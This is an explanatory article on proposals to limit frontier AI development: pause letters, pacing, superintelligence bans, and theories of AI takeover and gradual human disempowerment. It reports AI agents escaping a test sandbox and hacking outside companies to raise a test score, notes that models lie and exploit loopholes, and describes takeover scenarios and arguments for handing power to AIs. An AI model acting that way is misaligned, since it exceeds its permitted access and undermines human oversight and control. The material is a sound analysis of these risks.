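# Whether and how societies should agree to limit AI that could disempower humanity

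## Why limits on AI development are being debated

Limits on AI development are laws, treaties or agreements between companies that would slow, cap or forbid the development of the most capable AI systems. Supporters fear that humans could one day lose control of their future to AI, and that competition is driving companies and governments towards that point faster than anyone can make the technology safe. Opponents think this fear is exaggerated, doubt that any agreement would hold, or worry more about losing the lead to a rival, which in American debates nearly always means China. Researchers argued about this among themselves for years. In 2026 the heads of several of the largest AI companies publicly supported slowing down, while the US government mostly resisted.

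### The basic terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A general-purpose model can write, program and analyse, unlike a narrow system that does one job, such as playing chess. *Superintelligence*, which nobody has built yet, means AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Developers produce a model by adjusting its internal numbers through an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The total, counted in floating point operations (FLOP), is the model's *training compute*.

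*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that its developers intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for a system's tendency to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, and leaves open whose intentions count. A misaligned system can look well behaved for a long time. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the gap between a system's goals and its developers' intentions may not show until the system has more autonomy or capability.

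*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems that affect them. Bengio and colleagues define it more strictly in their glossary, as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear path to regaining it. If engineers switched off a runaway system after three days, those days would count as loss of control under the first definition but not the second.

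*Automated AI research* means AI systems doing the work of designing and training their successors. Researchers call the process recursive self-improvement when each generation speeds up the development of the next. AI already does some of this work. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Writing code is only part of research, so neither announcement means that AI can develop its successors without people. But recursive self-improvement could leave people much less time to react than earlier AI progress did, and this worry motivates most of the proposals for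 limits.

### The argument that supporters share

People who want limits rely on the same short argument, though they disagree about nearly everything else, including how likely disaster is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes independently of it, gives a careful version in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). Its steps are as follows.

1. Safety work takes time. At each stage, developers need long enough to make sure that the systems they build next will not escape human control. AI systems can do much of this work, and do it faster than people, but even then it matters how long they have.
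2. In some realistic scenarios competition leaves too little time. Companies or countries that fear being overtaken move to the next stage before anyone knows how to make it safe.
3. An actor who stops alone leaves the others racing. The danger remains, and now comes from whoever kept going.
4. So restraint must be collective: the actors who matter have to hold back together.

The argument for limits requires only that catastrophe be realistic enough to plan for, not that it be likely. Carlsmith uses this point to criticize people who accept that survival could require slowing down but still reject restraint. In scenarios where it does, Carlsmith writes, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". The criticism is fair for anyone who accepts that such scenarios are realistic. It does not apply to people who consider loss of control a silly worry, whom Carlsmith deliberately sets aside.

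Even if only collective restraint would work, it may not be achievable, and some versions of it might not be an improvement. Carlsmith concedes this, noting that an international regime could concentrate power dangerously or give ground to authoritarian governments, and that a slowdown would also delay the benefits of safe AI. Carlsmith therefore puts most weight on "building the brakes", meaning the ability to slow down if stronger evidence of danger arrives. Someone can support building that ability without supporting a slowdown now, and much of the politics of 2026 depended on that distinction.

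### Holding back alone and holding back together

A company or country practises individual restraint when it slows down without waiting for others to do the same. Carlsmith describes two ways of doing this. An actor that is far enough ahead can "burn a lead", using the time to work on safety without falling behind. Or it can drop out of the race, slowing or stopping even though others will overtake it. Some reasons for dropping out are strategic, such as easing the pressure on everyone else. A company may also refuse on moral grounds to be the one that destroys humanity, even if it expects somebody else to do so. After dropping out, it can still publish safety research for others to use.

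Unilateral restraint is attractive because a single cautious actor can slow down or drop out without negotiating with others or giving a new authority power over the whole field. But an actor in the lead can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts, which may not be long when everyone is racing. Dropping out does even less to restrain the companies that stay in.

Restraint is collective when several actors slow down because of their interactions with each other or with an outside authority. Carlsmith is most hopeful about national regulation, since one role of states is to solve coordination problems that private firms will not. On this view, the law should bar a company from proceeding until a neutral third party certifies that it has met clear safety standards, and the company's case for safety should be at least as detailed as those that regulators ask for in nuclear power or commercial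 aviation.

The problem is harder between countries, because no body has authority over states as a government does over companies. Carlsmith doubts that creating one would be desirable, even if it made AI safer. Governments have looser tools, including treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectorates such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and export controls. They also have one source of leverage particular to AI, because frontier models need large amounts of compute and the chips come from a very specific supply chain.

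### From an outsiders' letter to the companies' own appeal

The first prominent attempt to turn the argument into policy was an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 22 March 2023). It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors. The German broadcaster DW reported that the signers included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The list eventually passed 31,000 names.

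The six-month pause that the letter called for did not happen. Six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the organisers had failed to get a pause but had made it normal to voice deep fears about AI. By then the White House had obtained safety commitments from technology executives and Britain was preparing a summit on frontier AI. The European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, since ChatGPT was reaching the public in the same months. The investor Reid Hoffman thought the letter had done harm by damaging its writers' credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

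Soon afterwards, senior people at the labs began signing warnings. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and executives at Microsoft and Google signed a short statement on AI risk. Time reported that these signatures set it apart from earlier appeals. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signers want a prohibition on superintelligence. Axios reported that on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.

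On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had left a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, a limited case of one company restraining itself.

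One week later, on 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" frontier development. They did not ask any company to slow down then, and named no threshold or date at which one should.

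The letter had 1,134 signers at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Among them were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. About 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff signed, according to a tally that used LinkedIn headcounts and was reprinted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). Senior people signed at a much higher rate, so the letter is better evidence of alarm among senior staff than of a consensus among employees.

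The signers also wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but wanted a plan in case it was. Mowshowitz thought the letter had to be vague to attract so many signatures, and that the trade-off was worthwhile. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the letter was "softpedaling".

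Other critics doubted the signers' good faith. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "They could just stop," according to The Next Web. The shared argument only partly answers this. A company cannot end the race by leaving it, but one with a lead could give up some of that lead to work on safety. On the day of the letter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs for their talk of doom and called tight control of AI a betrayal of American values.

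Pressure to limit AI development rose again in September. Early in the month, a group of US state legislators called on AI companies to agree at once on a pacing framework that third parties could verify, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act (New York State Assembly, 2026). Days later, Axios reported that Pachocki thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger and personally estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at above 10%.

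On 12 September, Amodei published an essay that called for a deliberate slowdown and proposed ways to keep democracies ahead. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin, 2026) attributes the change of mood to the Hugging Face breach, an Anthropic report on attempts to misuse Claude for bioweapons research, and a gradual build-up of warnings. Martin adds that the labs might not follow through, because investors do not reward delay and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars.

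The Trump administration was not persuaded. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that week, "We can't pause," because China would not. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026).

Bessent was rejecting a pause, but most of the company leaders had asked for something milder. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a given jurisdiction. Martin attributes the preference for pacing to fatalism in the industry. On this view, someone will eventually build the technology, so an indefinite pause is impractical and the most one can hope for is to slow development enough to prepare safeguards. Supporters of a prohibition do not share this fatalism. The main positions are now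 as follows.

| Position | Who holds it | What it would limit |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Future of Life Institute and the signers of the *Statement on Superintelligence* | All development of superintelligence, until stated conditions are met |
| Verified US–China slowdown | AI Futures Project, in its proposal *AI 2040: Plan A* | The pace at which either country builds more capable AI, with checks on both |
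| Pacing led by democracies | Dario Amodei; Sam Altman and Elon Musk support the general call to slow down | The speed at which frontier models improve, while democracies keep their lead |
| No collective limits | Scott Bessent, for the Trump administration; Mark Zuckerberg opposes tight control | Nothing collectively; each company sets its own pace |

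## What it means for AI to disempower humanity

Human disempowerment is humanity's loss of meaningful influence over its own future. Most people in the debate could accept that definition, but it leaves open who, if anyone, takes that influence, how much of it people must lose, and whether they could get it back. Researchers answer these questions differently, so they can disagree about whether a given society is disempowered and which limits on AI would protect it.

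### Takeover, power grabs and erosion

Discussions of disempowerment often conflate three scenarios. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power for themselves. In a human power grab, a few people use AI to take power from everyone else, for instance by replacing soldiers who might have refused an order. In gradual erosion, companies, government offices and individuals each hand some decisions to AI for sensible reasons, until people no longer control how society as a whole is run, even though nobody has seized power. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes the three in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) but studies only takeover.

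AI takeover, coups by people using AI, and the gradual erosion of human influence call for different remedies. Better alignment makes takeover less likely, but an AI that obeys its owner could help that owner become a dictator, and erosion can continue even if every system does what its user asks. The essay *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* argues that erosion makes coups more likely. This is plausible because a state that needs fewer people has fewer people who could stop a coup. Limits on AI might also concentrate power, but that risk would come from the remedy rather than from AI.

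### Three forms of disempowerment by takeover

Writers on AI takeover usually argue that AI systems will gain power because money, computers and technology help with almost any goal. Bales points out that humans would not necessarily lose power as a result. Power in this sense is the capacity to do things ("power-to"), and one party can gain it without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer grows rich and also leaves other people more able to live as they like. Power over other people is different, but it need not disempower them either. For example, a basketball coach directs the players with their consent and for their benefit.

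Bales therefore distinguishes three answers to what people would have to lose to be disempowered. *Domination* means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, for example by forcing them to work for the systems' goals or to leave the systems switched on. *Incapacitation* means that people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives. An AI with an insatiable goal might take the land and energy people need without giving anyone orders. *Disenfranchisement* means that people lose influence over the shape of civilisation. In Bales's example, they keep a comfortable Earth while AI systems settle and run the rest of the galaxy.

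The galactic example shows that disenfranchisement can occur without incapacitation. The definition also leaves out a case in which nearly everyone would lose their say. If one person used AI to rule the world, humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would still be shaping civilisation.

Bales thinks that the most radical outcomes depend on strong assumptions. Some AI systems would need goals that span long periods and huge scales and are never satisfied. To dominate humanity, AI would probably also have to be in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to overpower people but not so capable that it has no use for human labour and human resistance can't harm it. It would have to gain more from force than from trade, even though war harms the winner too. AI outside this zone could still incapacitate humanity by taking resources. Bales finds the existing arguments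 for these assumptions speculative and leaves the question unsettled. The OpenAI breach of July 2026 supports only part of the case, because the agents seized access to pursue a narrow goal, a better test score.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of erosion. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems could not run without people. The second safeguard is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

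1. AI replaces human labour and judgement. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that do not, and states fear falling behind rival states. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move to harder ones. AI may be able to do the harder ones as well.
2. The economy depends less on people. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If wages shrink, people have less to spend, and firms have less reason to make what people want.
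3. The state depends less on people. A government that taxes AI profits has less need of educated, cooperative citizens, and automated police and armies do not refuse orders.
4. Culture loses a brake. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them used to disappear along with those communities. Ideas that AI systems create and pass on need no human community to survive.
5. The losses reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, and so win rules and attitudes that favour more automation.
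6. In the end people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

Fixing a problem in one part of society can cause problems in another. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays displaced workers an income, it solves the workers' immediate problem but leaves them dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but no longer direct the economy, the culture or the state. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Either could happen without any AI scheming, and aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

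The closest existing comparison is the rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or similar sources rather than from taxing its citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, also makes this comparison but overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The Gulf states are better evidence for relative disempowerment, since their citizens can be comfortable and still have little power over their rulers.

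*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that cultural losses are hard for people to notice and resist, because culture shapes the preferences by which they judge it. Someone whose wants have slowly changed feels no loss to protest against. This worry is serious but hard to test, since people whose preferences had been changed this way would complain as little as people who were simply content.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument for gradual disempowerment includes only feedback loops that make matters worse. Real societies also push back, and the mere expectation of powerful AI could set off political conflict before the technology arrives. The campaigns of 2026 support this to a degree, though they were mostly about sudden loss of control. In October, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) still presented gradual disempowerment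 as unfamiliar to the public. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect AI to help states predict and suppress unrest, and competition to displace those who hold out. That is a reason to fear that resistance would fail, but it doesn't show that it would.

*preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the assumption that today's institutions serve people well. If they serve people less well than the argument assumes, people have less influence to lose, but the means of correction that any remedy relies on are also weaker. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that such scenarios are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also raises the possibility of dealing with the problems as they appear. This would work only while the institutions that have to act still answer to people.

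### When a loss is permanent, and whose control it is

A useful definition of disempowerment has to distinguish it from ordinary delegation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of humanity's meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction, together with the permanent loss of every realistic way to regain it. Meaningful influence means that people can, in practice, use their institutions to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements. It doesn't require them to supervise every machine. Even deep dependence on AI therefore doesn't by itself count as permanent disempowerment, and people could be permanently disempowered while still healthy and wealthy.

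The second test is harder to apply, because thirty years without recovery would not prove that recovery was impossible. One way people could lose the ability to recover is by losing skills. The preconditions essay summarises a chain that Subramanyam Sahoo proposed in 2026, in which human inefficiency leads to more delegation, delegation erodes human capacities, and resistance becomes steadily less possible. The two tests also do not specify how influence is shared among people, so whether a world under a human dictator passes them depends on whose influence counts.

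*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes writers on loss of control for rarely defining control, and defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, control always belongs to someone and exists at a particular level. For example, a company can lose control of its customer service while keeping control of its strategy, and a change that gives its managers control may take control away from its staff.

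On this view, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms courts, for example, they may no longer be able to establish the truth, even though no AI runs them. Systems far below superintelligence can cause such losses, and some already have. The definition is useful for finding weak points in institutions but less useful for deciding whether to halt AI development, because it covers both a misbehaving airline chatbot and the end of human self-government. That decision depends mostly on how much control people lose.

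### Disempowerment of individual chatbot users

"Disempowerment" can also refer to what happens in a single conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Losing a skill does not by itself meet this definition, so someone who relies on GPS and has forgotten how to navigate by the stars is not disempowered for that reason.

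The researchers, two of them at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human rater's. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a user truly values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, such as an assistant confirming a delusion or a user outsourcing moral judgements.

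| Measure | Rate |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% of conversations |
| Signs that distorted beliefs had taken hold | 0.048% |
| Signs that users had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% of conversations on the topic |
| The same, society and culture, and healthcare and wellness | about 5% each |
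| The same, software development | under 1% |

The rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. The figures for actual harm are probably lower bounds, because a person who follows bad advice may never return to tell the chatbot. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably than average, so training on user ratings may not discourage such conversations.

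None of this measures humanity's influence over its future. AI can badly deceive a user in a country that people still firmly govern, and votes can stop mattering even when voters hold accurate beliefs and act on their own values. Sharma and colleagues suggest that situational disempowerment could contribute to gradual disempowerment if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone and their output reflects human values less well, though the study's data do not test this.

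### A prosperous society that AI advisers run

Suppose a country has high incomes and holds its elections on time, and every other major country is like it. Ministers ask AI advisers which laws to pass, and the advisers draft them. Parliament approves the budget the advisers recommend because none of its members understands the calculations well enough to write a better one. Ministers can legally refuse the advice but almost never do.

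| Definition | Are people disempowered? |
|---|---|
| Domination (Bales) | Only if the advisers' power is illegitimate, for instance because they could ignore people's interests |
| Incapacitation (Bales) | No; people can still build good lives |
| Disenfranchisement (Bales) | Largely yes, if ministers merely sign what they receive |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Yes, relatively; not absolutely |
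| Permanent disempowerment (Sienicki and Sienicki) | Only if people can no longer change course and have no realistic way to regain that ability |
| Loss of control (Chin and colleagues) | Not at the level of broad aims, if ministers still choose them and reliably achieve them |
| Situational disempowerment (Sharma and colleagues) | Unclear; it depends on whether ministers' beliefs are accurate and the laws fit their values |

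If the advisers rule by changing what ministers believe and want, Bales treats that as a similar problem to disenfranchisement, but not as disenfranchisement itself. In practice, it would be hard to tell a minister who signs blindly from one whom the adviser has persuaded, which makes the verdict on disenfranchisement less secure.

Mathematical definitions do not remove the difficulty. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) treats human power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals. Rich citizens with helpful machines might do well by that standard, which in its present form does not cover a person's ability to influence other people's power, and so misses much of politics. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who relies on an AI adviser and defines disempowerment at time *t* as

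*D(t) = V(alone) − E[V(t)]*

Here *V(alone)* is what the person could originally have attained with no adviser, and *E[V(t)]* is the expected value of how they carry on from time *t*. Both are judged by the person's original goals. A benevolent adviser lowers *D*, so our prosperous country might be better off with advisers by this measure. But the model also measures what people could still secure by their own choices, and under its assumptions this shrinks as the adviser's influence grows. The country could score well on the first measure and badly on the second, which matters most if the advisers ever turn out to be wrong.

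### Whether peaceful disempowerment would be bad

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, thinks that such a future could be good. In April 2024, commenting on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett complained that "disempowerment" was too vague, since it could cover a world where people receive under 1% of world income but live very well. Barnett developed the objection in January 2025, in a comment on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that the aristocracy lost much of its power in the industrial revolution, yet few people regret this, because aristocrats did not necessarily live worse and most other people gained. AIs may gain in the same way, and if AIs can have interests, an impartial observer has no obvious reason to count only human ones. People could live off what they own, as retirees do, and the law would protect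 them from stronger AIs as it now protects each person from the rest of society. Barnett defends only peaceful and lawful transfers of power and condemns seizure by force.

Other participants asked what people would have left to trade once machines did nearly everything better. If AIs also invested better, they might end up owning all the capital. One participant added that chimpanzees could hardly have set up a law to keep humans out of their habitat. Barnett expects so much abundance that dividends, welfare and charity would easily support people. Kulveit and colleagues take the opposite lesson from the aristocracy, citing an argument that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs despite all they owned. The comparison with retirees is also weak, because retirees vote and the people who uphold their claims expect to grow old themselves. AI-run institutions would have neither of these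 reasons to respect human property, and might not respect it unless somebody had built them to.

The moral half of Barnett's case is stronger. Bales concedes that if AIs with moral status already lived alongside humans and outnumbered them, it might be just for the AIs to have most of the influence. But it would not follow that people should choose to create that society, and limits on AI development are meant to settle whether they should.

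Others defend a handover because they think aligned AI might govern better than selfish and incompetent humans. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* warns that refusing could be a grave mistake. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people in San Francisco see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. One person building AI at a large lab told Teslo that it was "not my preferred outcome" but better than everyone dying. This defence depends on the AI really being aligned, and after a permanent handover people could not take power back if they had been wrong about that.

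### What a cap on training would miss

A cap on training compute is meant to prevent sudden takeover by delaying the more capable systems that could carry one out. It may do little about erosion, because the ministers in the example could go on deferring to existing models, and companies could go on replacing staff with them. The shell games essay predicts that weaker AIs will have changed the institutions that build superintelligence before it arrives.

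Kulveit and colleagues mostly propose measures governing how AI is used: human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI ownership of assets, taxes on AI revenue and better ways for citizens to be heard. They also want governments to track AI's share of GDP and its role in making law. They expect restrictions to help only temporarily, since each one gives up something valuable and gives an advantage to whoever ignores it. A country that kept people in charge could end up poorer than one that did not. The erosion of human influence therefore creates a coordination problem much like the race between AI companies, but with many more participants, including every employer and government office that could save money by delegating work to AI.

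Rules on how ministries and employers use AI would also leave a gap, because they would not have applied to the test in which OpenAI's agents broke out. Slowing development could help with both dangers by giving regulators and the public more time to adapt to each new generation of systems. But even if every country obeyed a ban on superintelligence for fifty years, AI advisers could still end up running those countries.

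## The case for prohibiting superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

Supporters of a prohibition want nobody to build superintelligence until there is good reason to think it is safe. They think slowing the race would not change its outcome. Three organisations make most of the case. The Future of Life Institute launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an agreement that governments could sign, and the non-profit ControlAI lobbies legislators to pursue such an agreement.

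### The Statement and its supporters

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The Statement doesn't specify who would judge whether these conditions are met or how governments would enforce the ban, which probably made it easier to sign.

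The signers are an unusual mixture. When the Statement came out on 22 October 2025, Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The institute's press release, which it reposted as *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders and Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. By July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. This support is broad, but it doesn't show whether most AI researchers want a ban.

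Russell says that the signers are not asking for a ban "in the usual sense", only for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers think could cause extinction. That fits the Statement's condition about scientific consensus. The condition about public support goes further, because the public could refuse superintelligence even after scientists agreed it was safe. It is also the only part of the Statement that bears on gradual erosion, which safe and obedient systems could still cause.

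### The argument from danger

The case for prohibition is that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe with present methods, and that a failure might leave no chance to try again. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the boldest version of this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. Four of their colleagues summarise the reasons in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

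Engineers shape an AI model's goals through training rather than writing them as code. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, but nobody can read a goal off the weights or edit one in. Developers therefore have to judge a model mostly by its behaviour, which may change in situations they never tested. Current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts to stop them. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, ControlAI's founder Miotti (2026) cites Dario Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps three percent of what happens inside AI models.

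These arguments justify a ban only if developers cannot learn from their failures as engineers usually do. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the Statement, compares developing superintelligence to the first nuclear test. Some of the scientists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extremely unlikely. Nobody has done an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, and Browne points out that leading AI scientists are warning of the opposite result.

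The argument's weakest premise, and the hardest to test, is that the first serious failure would also be the last. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, people noticed and the company paused its training. An optimist can say that developers got a warning and acted on it. MIRI's researchers can answer that people caught those agents because they were not yet very capable. All the evidence so far comes from systems that people could still switch off, so it can't settle the question.

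Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, so their case does not depend on the book's near-certainty. They point out that regulators of nuclear power and other industries demand strict precautions against far smaller risks. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. This version of the argument is much easier to accept but less decisive, because a milder limit might also reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of around five years "might reduce risk substantially", but they prefer to prepare for one lasting decades because nobody knows how long alignment will take.

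They also want to stop well before the danger is visible. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, when the driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is. Stopping early is also more practical, because before a dangerous model exists, governments only have to control the few who could train it rather than everyone who runs it.

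### The argument from consent

A second argument concerns who may take the risk, and it applies even for people who think disaster is fairly unlikely. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, makes it most directly in the press release Hardin wrote, saying that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". Bengio wants the public to have a much stronger say, and Browne writes of "widespread public consent". None of them develops the argument at length.

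Superintelligence would expose everyone to a risk of permanent disempowerment, including people who never use AI. They can't opt out, and nobody could compensate them if the worst happened. A handful of companies should not be free to impose this risk on everyone without their consent, just as a surgeon may not perform a dangerous operation on a patient who has not agreed to it, even if the surgeon sincerely expects it to go well. Voters can usually reverse a decision they dislike, but they could not do so after a permanent loss of influence.

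The institute supports this with a US poll that it released alongside the Statement. The poll found that 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the present unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, since someone can reject unregulated development and still want a regulated race. The relevant figure is the 64%, which is a clear majority, but the poll covered only Americans and the risk falls on everyone.

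The argument from consent can also be turned against waiting, since a person who dies of a disease that a superintelligence could have cured never agreed to the delay. If every affected person had to consent, neither building nor waiting would be permissible, so the argument can't depend on individual vetoes. Its defenders can reply that exposing people to a new danger is worse than withholding a benefit that nobody has yet. They can also reply that society can end a delay whenever it likes but can't undo a permanent loss of control. The second reply is stronger, though it offers nothing to those who die in the meantime. How many people might die this way is a question about the harm of delay, which is separate from consent.

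The argument is most convincing as a claim that the public, rather than a few companies, should choose whether to build superintelligence or wait. The public might reasonably choose either. The same principle would apply to the ban itself, because a government that imposed one on an unwilling population would also be deciding for people without asking them. The signers require public support for lifting a prohibition but don't mention needing it to start one, although their poll suggests they would have it in the United States.

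### ControlAI's campaign for a treaty

ControlAI wants governments to act on these arguments. Miotti proposes that the United States ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate a "trust but verify" agreement with other countries. Members would prevent its development on their own territory and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone else who attempted it. Miotti thinks this is feasible because the supply chain for advanced chips depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and most of the leading designs come from Nvidia. Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence first and then build a coalition.

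The campaign has gone furthest in Britain. By 5 May 2026 it had the support of 125 parliamentarians, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. ControlAI won this support through more than 160 meetings, a high success rate for a small organisation that relied mostly on cold emails and calls. It also drafted an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament. The bill is unlikely to become law because private members' bills very rarely do, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

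Miotti counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who warn of extinction and want binding limits, up to a ban, but the two groups backed different texts. The British supporters backed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" and does not mention a prohibition. The Canadian text does call for a prohibition, and more than 30 MPs and senators support it, according to the AI Governance Tracker. In the United States, ControlAI (2026) had briefed over 90 congressional offices by March, though this does not mean those offices endorsed its proposals.

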